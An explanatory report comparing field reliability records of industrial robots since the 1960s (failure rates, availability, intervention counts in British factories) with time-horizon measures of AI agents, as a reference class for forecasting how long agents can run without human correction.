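# Field reliability records of industrial robots as a baseline for forecasting AI agent autonomy

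## What does it mean to run without human correction?

Industrial robots are programmable machines, usually jointed arms, that weld, lift, paint or assemble in factories. They have been in use since the 1960s, and some of their makers and owners kept records of how often they broke down and how long repairs took. AI agents, which are much newer, are AI models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks in many steps. Anyone who wants to give an agent work will want to know how long it can run before a person has to correct it, and factory owners had to ask much the same about robots decades earlier. Can the history of one kind of automation help us predict how soon another will work unattended?

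The answer depends on what "unattended" means, and reliability engineers have more precise terms for this than everyday speech does. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, traces these terms to nineteenth-century insurers, which needed to set profitable premiums on ships and lives.

### Failure rate, repair time and availability

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment, given that no failure has happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading: it holds for this instant and may change in the next, and only the units still working count towards it. The simplest case is a hazard that stays constant at some value λ per hour. The average time to failure is then 1/λ, as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on ageing equipment, sets out. For a machine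 that goes back to work after each repair, the matching figure is the mean time between failures (MTBF): operating hours divided by the number of failures in those hours. The probability R(t) that the machine runs for t hours without a failure is

R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

NIST uses "hazard rate" only for things that nobody repairs and "repair rate" for machines that return to service, because a repair may leave a machine better or worse than before. If the rate is constant and repairs return the machine to its condition before the failure, the two rates are equal and the formula applies to the time from any repair to the next failure.

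At t = MTBF, the formula gives exp(−1), or 37%, so nearly two runs in three end before the mean time. This happens because a minority of very long runs raises the average.

Repair time enters through availability, the share of scheduled time in which a machine is able to work:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

An early robot gives a worked example. *Designing robots for industrial environments* (1975), a conference paper on the Unimate robot, put the design's capability at an MTBF of 400 hours and an average uptime of 98%. Turning the formula round, the mean repair time is 400 × (1/0.98 − 1), or about 8 hours. That is an inference from the two published numbers, and it has to cover everything that kept the robot idle after a failure, including any wait for a technician or a spare part. With a constant hazard, such a robot has a 98% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift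 and a 90% chance of getting through a forty-hour week. In a year of two-shift working, some 4,000 hours, it would fail about ten times. (The 98% for the shift and the 98% for availability are different quantities. They agree here only because a shift and a repair happen to last about equally long.)

Availability alone is a poor guide to how much attention a machine needs. A robot that fails every 4 hours and takes five minutes to fix has an availability of 98%, but somebody must stay near it all day. A robot with the same availability that fails every 400 hours needs a repair only once in ten weeks of single shifts.

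Factories also calculate availability in different ways. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* gives four possible definitions for semiconductor plants alone, and the equipment standard from the industry association SEMI has separate metrics for total, operational, equipment-dependent and supplier-dependent uptime. The choice of definition can matter a good deal. If six of the eight repair hours were spent waiting for a part, a factory that excluded waiting time would report about 99.5% availability for the same robot with the same faults.

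### Why an MTBF of 100,000 hours is not an eleven-year life

A manufacturer can arrive at an MTBF of 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years of continuous running, in six weeks. It runs 1,000 units for 1,000 hours each, counts ten failures, and divides the million unit-hours by ten. The result may be a good estimate of the failure rate in the first six weeks, but it contains no information about the ninth year, so it doesn't show that a machine will last 11.4 years.

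The ninth year may be very different, because hazard rates change with age. Over a product's life, the rate typically follows what engineers call the bathtub curve. NIST describes a high rate that drops quickly over the first weeks or months, then a long level stretch, then a climb as materials wear out. The constant-hazard formula fits only the level stretch. Siemens likewise applies MTBF to the phase when its components have a constant failure rate, and defines service life as the time until wear or ageing sets in. A part can therefore have an MTBF of 100,000 hours and a service life of five years. About 8% of the parts in continuous use would fail in each of those five years, and after that the rate would rise.

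A NIST example about fuel pumps shows why the shape of the hazard curve matters. The pumps run 800 hours a year, and their hazard rises with age. Their mean life is roughly 7,200 hours, and about 30% fail within five years. With a constant hazard and the same mean life, 43% would fail in that time. A forecaster who knew only the mean and assumed a constant hazard would therefore expect too many early failures and too few late ones.

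Datasheet figures can also be wrong about the rate itself. In *Disk failures in the real world*, Schroeder and Gibson used replacement records for about 100,000 computer disks to check what a datasheet figure of a million hours meant in use. Network Computing's *The Truth About Storage Reliability*, which covered that study and a similar one from Google, put the actual failure rate at typically more than four times the 0.88% a year that a million hours implies. Part of the gap may be a matter of definition, since owners sometimes have to replace disks that the maker would not call broken.

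The failure rate of reliable machines is also hard to measure, because the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of failures observed and very little on the number of machines. According to NIST, a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of a thousand fail. The relative error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so an MTBF estimated from four failures is uncertain by about half its value, and one estimated from a hundred by about a tenth.

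### A broken part, a stopped line, a person who has to act

All these formulas require a count of failures, but none of them defines failure. NIST leaves the definition to the engineer and the customer. In practice, people use the word for three different events.

A robot failure, in the narrow sense, is a stop caused by a broken or faulty part of the robot itself, such as a burned-out motor or a frayed cable. A line stop is any halt in production, and most of its possible causes have nothing to do with the robot's parts, such as an empty feeder, a crooked workpiece or a jam in the next machine. An intervention is any occasion on which a person must act before work can continue, whether or not anything is broken. These events don't always occur together. A part with a backup can break without stopping anything, a crooked workpiece can stop the line and require a worker even though the robot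 is in perfect order, and some stops clear without help. Makers of semiconductor equipment learned to count these events separately. *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment* (Weidman, 2009) lists both mean time between failures (MTBF) and mean time between assists or interrupts.

Even when only broken parts count as failures, a production line fails much more often than each of its robots. If the robots fail independently and any one failure halts the line, the line's failure rate is the sum of theirs. Fifty robots in a row, each with an MTBF of 400 hours, will stop the line once every 8 hours on average. A forecaster who uses the robot's figure for the line, or the line's figure for the robot, will be wrong by a factor of fifty.

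Of the three events, intervention applies most directly to AI agents, since software has no mechanical parts to wear out. The match is imperfect because an agent can do the wrong thing and keep running. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, only two of which changed anything in the outside world. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. An intervention log would have no entry for that message unless somebody noticed the mistake. "It ran without human correction" can therefore mean that the work needed no correction or that nobody corrected it. The same is true of a robot that makes a bad weld if an inspector doesn't find it until a week later.

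### Running hours, work cycles and human hours

A failure rate also needs a measure of how long or how much the robot ran. SEMI's standard has separate metrics for the mean time, the mean number of cycles and the mean amount of work between failures. If a robot completes a weld every 30 seconds, a mean time between failures of 400 hours is equivalent to one failure in 48,000 cycles. If each weld takes five minutes, it is one failure in only 4,800. Whether time or cycles is the fairer measure depends on what causes the damage. Siemens notes that the service life of a relay, a switch with moving contacts, depends mainly on the number of operations and the load, and much less on calendar time.

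Running time is a misleading measure for AI agents. A robot that runs longer between stops is a better robot, but an agent may run longer only because it is floundering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Counting steps or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) has the same defect.

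Researchers have therefore turned to a clock that does not depend on the agent at all, namely the time that a human would need for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built a measure on it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from one-second choices to projects of many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the researchers estimated the times for the rest. Then AI agents tried each task about eight times, and for each agent the team fitted a curve that links its chance of success to the human time t:

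P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any probability p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is thirty minutes, a quarter of that. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

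A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. METR rejects this second, common reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in two hours. Repetition doesn't make a task longer either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the welding robot with its 48,000 cycles has never done a task longer than a single weld. An MTBF of 400 hours therefore can't be compared with a time horizon, even though both are given in hours.

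Using human completion time to measure task difficulty has its own problems. The time depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The method is also running out of sufficiently long tasks. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities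 are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A longer horizon does not translate directly into less human work. METR (2026) warns in a note on the measure's limits that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. Under the availability formula, if the time between failures and the time to fix each one both double, availability stays the same.

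### Reference class, prior and calibration

Using robots to forecast AI agents also requires two terms from forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases used to set expectations for a new one. For example, someone who wants to know how long a kitchen renovation will take can find out how long other people's took before looking at the builder's plan. A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before looking at direct evidence on the case. It can come from a reference class.

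How much a prior should count depends on how closely the new system resembles the old ones. Suppose failure rates are constant and older robots failed four times in 1,600 hours, an MTBF of 400 hours. A new model then runs for 1,600 hours and fails once. A forecaster who thinks the old robots are fully comparable can pool the two records, for a total of five failures in 3,200 hours, and expect 640 hours between failures. One who thinks they are only half as relevant might count them as two failures in 800 hours, which gives an estimate of 800 hours for the new model. The resemblance between robots and AI agents is much more doubtful than the resemblance between two models of robot.

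Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about twenty of a hundred events given a 20% chance should occur. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), her middle guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative. If she is calibrated, results will exceed her upper figure in about a fifth of such forecasts, so one overshoot would be only weak evidence against her calibration, but several misses in a row on the same side would be much stronger evidence.

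## How often have industrial robots failed since the 1960s?

Joseph Engelberger, whose firm Unimation built the Unimate robot, published the first count of robot failures in 1974, covering three million hours of the machines' work. *The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robots* (2020) dates research on robot reliability from his account. Since then, manufacturers, users, government institutes and trade magazines have published mean times between failures (MTBFs) ranging from under 100 hours to 120,000 hours. Robots became more reliable over that time, but the figures also differ because their publishers counted different things, on fleets of different ages, and some of them sold robots.

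### Early robots, 1974 to 1986

The maker's 1975 paper gives the Unimate an MTBF of 400 hours. The 2020 review, drawing on a textbook, gives 500 hours, with eight-hour repairs, over a ten-year period. Both give an availability of about 98%. Three million hours would contain 7,500 failures at an MTBF of 400 hours, or 6,000 at 500 hours, and either number is enough to estimate the average to within a few per cent.

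*Designing robots for industrial environments* presents the 400 hours as what the design was capable of, and mentions a management system for bringing performance up towards that theoretical level. Robots in the field were presumably doing worse at the time. The figure is therefore safer to read as an upper limit the maker thought it could reach than as the average customers got.

*The Prospects and Introduction of Industrial Robots*, a paper for the Society of Automotive Engineers, describes the "crazy motion" of the first robots in car plants. Defective motors in their magnetic memory drums made some robots crush both the workpiece and themselves. Other robots stopped in slightly the wrong place because of broken axle bearings, which mechanics found when they overhauled the machines. Mechanics would probably have logged such a failure under the date of the overhaul, however long the robot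 had been working badly.

*A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies* (Jones, 1986), a doctoral thesis at Imperial College, records some of the problems British users had with robots. At Hoover Universal, robot motors overheated and mechanical parts bent under load. The managing director said the robot makers built too few robots to get their quality right. At Clares' Equipment, stoppages on a robot system at one time usually lasted four days. If a robot there had run for 400 hours between failures, as the Unimate did, and the factory had worked round the clock, four-day stoppages would have reduced the robot's availability to 81%.

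Jones himself calls these anecdotes. His search for something more rigorous found only one study, a Japanese survey that he knew second-hand and credits to a K. Sato in 1982. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a report from the Japanese labour ministry's safety institute, gives the same numbers but credits them to a questionnaire that the magazine *Nikkei Mechanical* ran in September 1981. The next item in the report's reference list is a maintenance article by a Sato, so the credit to Sato may come from a mix-up between the two references.

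The survey found an MTBF under 100 hours in 28.7% of cases, between 100 and 250 hours in 12.2%, between 250 and 500 in 19.5%, and between 500 and 1,000 in 14.7%. In total, 75.1% fell below 1,000 hours, and only 8.5% exceeded 2,500. The median lies between 250 and 500 hours, or at about 370 if cases are spread evenly within that range. This estimate is close to the maker's figure of 400 hours for the Unimate.

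Jones regretted that he had no sample size for the survey. It may have been 164, because all eight percentages match, to within a tenth of a point, counts of 47, 20, 32, 24, 17, 8, 2 and 14 out of that total. If so, the broad shape of the distribution is still trustworthy, but the 8.5% at the top represents only 14 cases.

The survey covered more kinds of trouble than faults in the robots themselves. Respondents could name several kinds, and 66.9% named control system faults, 45.5% badly fitting jigs and tools, 23.5% faults of the robot's body, and 19.9% programming and other operating errors. Another 11.1% named "runaway", an erratic movement that nobody can reproduce, caused by electrical noise or something similar. Kawaguchi and colleagues also reprint a car plant's list of failures on its spot-welding robots. The list includes seals, servo valves and gears, along with damaged welding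 guns, burst cooling hoses and corrections to the position of a weld, an intervention that may not involve a robot failure.

Japanese makers were by then claiming large improvements, which did not impress Kawaguchi and colleagues. They put the makers' best claimed MTBF at 2,500 hours and added that a robot becomes much more troublesome once a user has built it into a production system. The description of a later book on robot reliability and safety, by the Ottawa engineer Dhillon, also gives 2,500 hours as the best MTBF that robots had achieved "according to some published literature". That figure may well come indirectly from the same claim. It conflicts with the magazine's survey, in which some robots had already passed 2,500 hours.

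All these figures leave out the robots that users gave up on. Jones cites Aston University research on British robot users between 1979 and 1982. In 44% of cases the first application failed, and in half of those the firm abandoned robots altogether. A robot in storage adds no failures or operating hours to the average, so the published MTBFs of the period describe the applications that worked well enough to keep.

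### Machine tools of the same period

Jones gathered four studies of machine tools to see whether robots were less reliable than other factory machinery. Like robots, machine tools have motors, hydraulics and, in newer models, computer control.

A British industry association surveyed 9,410 metal-cutting machines in 15 workshops in 1974, nearly all of them conventional. Breakdowns took 2% of production time on average, ranging from 0.6% to 4.4%. The association then surveyed 191 computer-controlled machines, which were five and a half years old on average, and found that breakdowns took 7.6% of production time, nearly four times as much. Maintenance staff had trouble finding the cause of faults in the newer machines and often worked by trial and error, which Jones gives as part of the explanation.

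A study of 35 computer-controlled machines from one maker, Alfred Herbert, covered their first year of use. The mean time to failure was 430.5 hours for the controls, 950.5 for the hydraulics and 278.5 for the mechanical parts. If a failure in any of these stops the machine, it would stop about every 144 hours. Each stop lasted about 25 hours, and repair took a third of that time. These figures give an availability of 85%, in line with the 82% to 85% the study reported.

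The remaining study, by D. J. Bennett in 1978, relied mostly on the records of manufacturers' service engineers. It found a similar MTBF, 140 hours, and an average stop of 8.8 hours. Bennett equated that downtime with 2.5% of operating time, but 8.8 hours lost after every 140 would be nearly 6%. The MTBF and the average stop probably come from different groups of machines.

An early robot that ran 370 or 400 hours between failures thus ran two or three times as long as a computer-controlled machine tool. Its claimed 98% availability equalled that of a conventional machine tool, but assumed eight-hour repairs. If each failure had stopped it for 25 hours, as on the Alfred Herbert machines, a robot with an MTBF of 400 hours would have been available 94% of the time. Early robots seem to have had ordinary reliability for machinery of their day, and users who found them unreliable were probably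 comparing them with simpler equipment or with the manufacturers' claims.

### Car plants and user surveys, 1994 to 2017

By the 1990s car plants had robots with more than a decade of service. *Imaging technology for robot maintenance and calibration* (Starr, Kennedy and Wynne, 1994) used historical data on over 400 of them, from five makers, doing welding, sealing and handling. Robots accounted for 20% of the downtime on their production lines. Positional failures, in which the arm no longer went where its program sent it, caused 45% of that robot downtime, and the drives (motors, gears, bearings and brakes) caused 25%. No single component stood out. According to the paper, robots begin to wear out after 10 to 15 years.

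Even the car industry, with hundreds of robots in one place, left little usable failure data. Shares of downtime can't be turned into an MTBF without the operating hours and the number of stops. The same researchers published a further analysis of about 200 mature robots in 1999, but according to the 2020 review, its failure histories were not detailed enough for a good estimate of the failure rate.

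(The 1994 sample has grown in the retelling. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, gives the same 20%, 45% and 25%, but as data from more than 400 factories. Sickler ran a company that sold robot monitoring. It looks very much as though 400 robots became 400 factories somewhere along the way.)

Users elsewhere still reported MTBFs like those of the 1970s. Dhillon and Aleem surveyed Canadian companies for *A report on robot reliability and safety in Canada* (2000) and found that robot-related problems generally numbered fewer than 50 a year. According to the 2020 review, the most common MTBF in the survey was 500 to 1,000 hours, within a range of 500 to 3,000, and most repairs took one to four hours. A robot with an MTBF of 750 hours would fail six or seven times a year if it ran for 5,000 hours, which was about the most that was typical in Canada. Users named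 software faults, human error and circuit boards as the main sources of failure. The Canadian MTBFs are probably too low to compare with a manufacturer's figure, because an operator's mistake is not a robot failure in the narrow sense. Only slightly more than half of the companies kept reliability records, which suggests that many answers came from memory.

Toyota's reported MTBF is much higher. *The robot reliability design and improvement method and the advanced Toyota production system* (Sakai and Amasaka, 2007) analysed robot defects with Weibull curves, a standard way of modelling a hazard rate that changes with age. The 2020 review describes the data as the defects of 300 robots on a car assembly line and gives an MTBF that reached about 30,000 hours. At 6,000 hours a year, roughly three-shift working, a fleet of that size would still have about sixty failures annually, enough for a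 decent estimate. This is the strongest published evidence that a user, and not only a maker, has seen MTBFs in the tens of thousands of hours, but it comes from a company famous for its maintenance, reporting on its own improvement programme.

Toyota's mean time between failures (MTBF) is 30 to 60 times the figure Canadian users most often gave only seven years earlier. Better robots can account for part of the difference. The rest is probably due to what was counted as a failure, because the Canadian figures include failures caused by software and operators, while the Toyota study covers defects in the robots.

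A less celebrated car plant offers a useful check. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) used seven years of maintenance data to estimate the chance that each robot in a paint shop would run for a given time without failing. For 10,000 hours the chances ranged from 15% for the worst robot to 62% for the best. The study assumed a constant failure rate, so the formula R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF) can be turned round:

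MTBF = −t / ln R(t)

This gives about 5,300 hours (10,000 / 1.897) for the worst robot and about 20,900 hours (10,000 / 0.478) for the best. The study also gives chances of 2% to 39% for 20,000 hours. Under a constant failure rate, these are the squares of the 10,000-hour chances, apart from rounding, so they add no independent evidence.

Majid and Fudzin (2017), in *Study on robots failures in automotive painting line*, found a lowest MTBF of 5,280 hours in the top-coat line of a car plant. That gives a 15% chance of surviving 10,000 hours, so the two papers probably describe the same robots and should count as one field study. They name the servo motors, which drive the robot's joints and are part of the robot under any definition, as the main cause of failure.

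The fourfold spread between the robots could be due to chance. At 6,000 hours a year, each would have run 42,000 hours in seven years, with the worst failing eight times and the best twice. At 95% confidence, two failures in 42,000 hours are compatible with any MTBF from about 5,800 to 170,000 hours, and eight failures with about 2,700 to 12,000. These ranges overlap, and the best and worst of many identical robots will differ widely by chance alone. The plant's typical MTBF, around 10,000 hours, is a better guide than either extreme.

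### Makers' specifications and the record as a whole

Makers now quote much longer times between failures. Sickler lists claims of 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 hours, and one that a new robot will run for up to 43 years before it fails. Formic's *when automation fails is the robot to blame*, a robot vendor's blog post, says some FANUC and ABB models are reaching 100,000 hours. The 2020 review gives an average declared MTBF of 50,000 to 60,000 hours, or 20 to 100 million work cycles. The specifications are two to nineteen times higher than the paint shop figures.

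The highest figure for mean time between failures (MTBF) comes from China. *Ten-Year Achievements and Future Prospects* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade in which robots were one of ten priority fields in the country's manufacturing strategy. It reports that the MTBF of Chinese industrial robots rose from 20,000 hours to as much as 120,000, which is the top of the range and not an average. The paper also says that some high-end Chinese robots have not yet had sufficient long-term testing in the field, and that foreign brands still supply the great majority of robots in the main processes of car making, where a stoppage is most expensive.

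| Date | Who reported | Robots covered | What counted as failure | MTBF (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Unimation, the maker | Unimates; three million hours in Engelberger's account | Maker's own assessment of the design | 400 (500 in later accounts) |
| 1981 | *Nikkei Mechanical*, in Kawaguchi and colleagues | Perhaps 164 answers | Respondents' own judgement; reported troubles include tooling and programming | Median 250–500; 8.5% over 2,500 |
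| 1994 | Starr and colleagues | Over 400 in car plants | Positional, drive and other robot faults | None; robots caused 20% of line downtime |
| 2000 | Dhillon and Aleem | Canadian users | Users' own judgement; software and human error among the main sources | Most often 500–1,000 |
| 2007 | Sakai and Amasaka, with MTBF from the 2020 review | 300 at Toyota | Robot defects | About 30,000 |
| 2015 | *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* | One paint shop, seven years | Failures in the plant's maintenance data | 5,300–20,900 (calculated from reliability) |
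| 2019 | Makers' claims, in Sickler | New models | Makers' own definitions | 40,000–100,000 |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Chinese industrial robots | Industry figure | Up to 120,000 |

Few field studies have been published since 2015, and the table would look different if car makers published their failure data. The rows do not form a trend because the definition of failure changes in nearly every row.

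### Why makers and users report different numbers

A maker's MTBF normally covers only the arm and controller. The user also has a gripper or welding gun, sensors and wiring, often custom-made for the job, and *The Review of Reliability Factors* identifies this equipment as the least reliable part of the installation. If any failure stops the robot, the failure rates add. Suppose the arm and controller together fail once in 60,000 hours and the attached equipment once in 1,500. The user then sees a failure every 1,463 hours on average, so the maker's and user's figures can both be correct despite the large difference. Doubling the MTBF of the arm and controller would raise the user's figure only to 1,481 hours.

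This alone could explain the difference between a modern specification and what Canadian users reported, but it can't explain the paint shop's results, because the leading cause of failure there was a motor inside the robot.

People also disagree about when a robot has failed. For the fifteen-year-old robots that Starr and colleagues measured, the maker recommended a tolerance of ±0.35 mm, while the user required ±1 mm. One robot's error grew from about 2 mm to 3 mm over an afternoon, then approached 10 mm before the robot failed. By then, its error had exceeded both tolerances for hours. A log of stoppages would record one failure at the end of the afternoon, and would omit a robot that drifted without stopping.

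Failures are most frequent at the start of a robot's life. ANSI's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1992) set out guidelines for reliability acceptance testing, which, according to the 2020 review, lets the maker find and fix early faults before shipment. Those faults never enter a customer's records. Analysts can also remove early faults from the data afterwards. *Fault data screening and failure rate prediction framework-based bathtub curve on industrial robots* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2020) fits a bathtub curve to a robot's failure data, locates the end of the early period, and screens the data before estimating the failure rate. Screening can change the estimate a lot. A robot that fails three times in its first 1,000 hours and twice in the next 20,000 has an MTBF of 4,200 hours over the whole period and 10,000 after screening. The second figure is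 better for a buyer who wants to know about the third year of service, but it leaves out three failures that the buyer's maintenance crew had to deal with.

As robots age, owners replace parts and whole robots before they break. The 2020 review recommends a new battery every year and a full overhaul every three to five years, with new filters, fans, connectors and seals. *The Failure Prediction for Robot Reducer by Machine Learning* (Tanaka, Takagi and colleagues, 2019) describes how car plants monitor reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, because one broken reducer may stop every production line. If a technician replaces a reducer because its readings look wrong, the statistics don't count a failure, although the reducer would soon have broken. Majid and Fudzin calculated when a plant should replace a paint-line robot. Keeping the old one would cost 825,000 Malaysian ringgit in its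 sixth year, against about 766,000 a year for a new one, so they advised the plant to replace it by the end of year five. A plant that follows this policy has no failure records for older robots.

Fast growth also keeps a fleet young. Chen and colleagues report that the number of robots working in China grew from 257,000 in 2015 to 2.03 million in 2024. At least 87% of the 2024 fleet had therefore been in service for less than ten years, and the wear-out that Starr and colleagues saw in older robots had hardly begun. An MTBF of 120,000 hours, or 20 years at 6,000 hours a year, can only describe the failure rate of such young robots.

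Some reliability estimates come from models of a robot's components rather than counts of failed robots. Engineers need such estimates because a new design has no field record. *An improved reliability assessment of a modular robot controller*, a 2018 MIT thesis by Hausladen, estimated the reliability of a controller's drive system by combining a diagram of which parts depend on which with models of the physical processes by which electrical components fail. But a component model includes only the failures its author thought of, and those probably don't include a loose connector or damage from a forklift.

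How fast a robot cycles also matters. At one cycle every nine seconds, the declared 20 million cycles take 50,000 hours. A packing robot that makes 100 picks a minute completes them in about 3,300 hours, and completes 100 million in under 17,000. If wear depends on the number of movements, the specification in hours is valid only for robots that cycle slowly.

The mean time to failure also depends on which hours are counted. The 2020 review calculates it by subtracting the downtime due to failures from the robot's production hours, then dividing by the number of failures. With 5,000 production hours, 40 hours of downtime and ten failures, the result is 496 hours. Replacing production hours with all 8,760 hours of the year would raise it to 872.

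Differences in what counts as part of the robot are probably the largest cause of the gap between specifications and user surveys, since they can change the reported failure rate by a factor of forty even when everyone reports honestly. The smaller gap between specifications and the paint shop's record is harder to explain. Heavy use, age and optimistic specifications are all plausible causes.

### How many hours does it take to prove an MTBF?

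A sceptical user might simply test the maker's claim. Suppose a group of robots runs for H hours in total without a failure. If their true MTBF is T and the failure rate is constant, the probability of such a clean record is exp(−H/T). To be 95% confident that the MTBF is at least T, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

exp(−H/T) ≤ 0.05, so H ≥ T × ln 20 ≈ 3T

Supporting a claimed MTBF therefore takes at least three times that many operating hours with no failures. The Unimate's 400 hours would require 1,200 hours, or about seven weeks of continuous running by one robot. Toyota's 30,000 hours would require 90,000, or fifteen robots running 6,000 hours each in a year. A specification of 100,000 hours would require 300,000, which is about 34 years of continuous running by one robot or a year of three-shift operation by fifty.

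A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7T, and two raise it to 6.3T. Even if the true MTBF is exactly 100,000 hours, fifty robots have only a 5% chance of getting through that year without a failure. For them to have an even chance of passing, the true MTBF would have to be about 430,000 hours. A maker who wants a fair test must allow for some failures and run the test for many more robot-hours.

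Few users could have run such a test. Jones cites a survey of British robot users in the late 1970s in which 73% of the firms had bought just one robot. A firm running one robot on two shifts, about 4,000 hours a year, could have confirmed an MTBF of 400 hours in under four months, but confirming 2,500 hours would have taken nearly two years without a failure. A plant with ten modern robots on three shifts accumulates 60,000 hours a year, so it would need five years without a failure to confirm 100,000 hours. By then, the robots might be due for replacement according to Majid and Fudzin's calculations.

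Disproving an MTBF claim takes far less evidence than confirming one. If the worst robot in the paint shop did fail eight times in 42,000 hours, the probability of at least eight failures with a true MTBF of 40,000 hours would be about one in 70,000. Even allowing for its being the worst of its group, 40,000 hours was not a realistic figure for that robot in that job.

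## How often does a robot line need a person when the robot is not broken?

A robot that never broke would still need people to free jammed parts, clean welding guns and restart the line. Few researchers have counted both these interventions and robot failures on the same machines. Jones did so in four British factories for a 1986 thesis. In 64,281.5 hours of robot operation, robot parts failed 185 times, or once every 347 hours on average. That is close to the median of about 370 hours in the Japanese survey of 1981. But production stopped 5,602 times, or once every 11.5 robot-hours. A typical line had about ten robots, so somebody had to deal with a stop roughly once an hour.

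### Seventy robots in four factories

Jones wrote to more than thirty robot users, and six of them let him study their robots at length. At two of the six, the foreman had no time to fill in forms. That left four factories with 70 robots between them, at a time when Britain had fewer than 1,800. Factories A and B built motor vehicles, F made car components and H made aircraft.

For every interruption, the staff recorded how long it lasted, how the line stopped, what caused it, what they did about it, who noticed it and who fixed it. For A and B, Jones converted logs that the maintenance workers already kept. Most of the records date from the second half of 1983.

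Dividing each line's scheduled hours, stoppages included, by its number of incidents gives the average interval between them.

| Line | Work | Robots | Scheduled hours | Incidents | Interval between incidents | Robot failures | Robot MTBF (hours) | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arc welding | 12 | 629 | 743 | 51 minutes | 4 | 1,887 | 31% |
| B5 | Spot welding | 8 | 745.5 | 662 | 68 minutes | 10 | 596 | 13% |
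| B6 | Spot welding, some gluing | 23 | 1,077 | 1,553 | 42 minutes | 56 | 442 | 19% |
| B7 | Spot welding, some gluing | 23 | 974.5 | 1,820 | 32 minutes | 47 | 477 | 19% |
| F | Spot welding | 2 | 1,166.5 | 811 | 86 minutes | 65 | 36 | 28% |
| H (two systems) | Trimming and drilling panels | 2 | 1,252 | 13 | 96 hours | 3 | 417 | 17% |
| All | | 70 | 5,844.5 | 5,602 | 63 minutes | 185 | 347 | 21% |

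Line A had the most reliable robots but lost the largest share of its time. Line F had by far the least reliable robots, yet it ran longer between stops than A. The exact MTBFs deserve little weight because A's is based on four failures and F's reflects 51 faults in the hydraulic power supply, 31 of which occurred on one robot in less than a week. Without those 51 faults, the MTBF for all 70 robots would be 480 hours. But even if these figures were far off, A's robots would still be much more reliable than F's.

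H's two systems went four days of scheduled time between incidents, but they still needed people. An operator loaded each panel by hand, and the factory set aside separate periods for reprogramming, which Jones didn't count as interruptions. Here too, availability is a poor guide to the need for attention. B7 stopped 180 times as often as H, but the two lost almost the same share of their time because a fault in the control cabinet of one of H's robots took 172 hours to fix.

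Lines B6 and B7 had the same design and were in the same factory, but B7 had 30% more stops per hour. There were too many incidents for chance to explain the difference. A forecaster should therefore expect an error of that size even when the reference class is a line of the same design in the same factory.

Night shifts reported incidents poorly, and 1,161 of the recorded incidents have no duration. Most of those were probably short. If workers also left out some short stops, the true intervals were shorter than those in the table. Jones admits that assigning a cause to each incident was largely a matter of judgement.

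### What stopped the lines

Jones classed 1,635 incidents (29.2%) as related to the robot, or one every 39 robot-hours. Only 185 of these were failures of robot parts such as cables, fuses, arm components and control cabinets. In most of the rest, the robot's controller had halted it, or there was trouble with the welding gun or other tool on its arm. The most common causes, together with all the robot failures, account for four-fifths of incidents.

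| Cause | Share of incidents | Share of lost time | Mean stop (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem in other equipment | 28.8% | 21.6% | 11 |
| Failed weld | 11.2% | 2.1% | 5 |
| Controller halted the robot | 8.8% | 2.4% | 4 |
| Problem with the robot's tool | 8.4% | 6.7% | 13 |
| Poor quality of work | 8.0% | 7.9% | 19 |
| Variation in the workpieces | 7.5% | 4.1% | 9 |
| Failed component in other equipment | 4.2% | 12.9% | 45 |
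| Robot failure | 3.3% | 22.7% | 98 |

Robot failures were rare but led to long stops, though well over half of the time in the last row comes from the single 172-hour stop at H. Excluding that stop, the mean stop after a robot failure was 37 minutes, and robot failures caused about 10% of the lost time.

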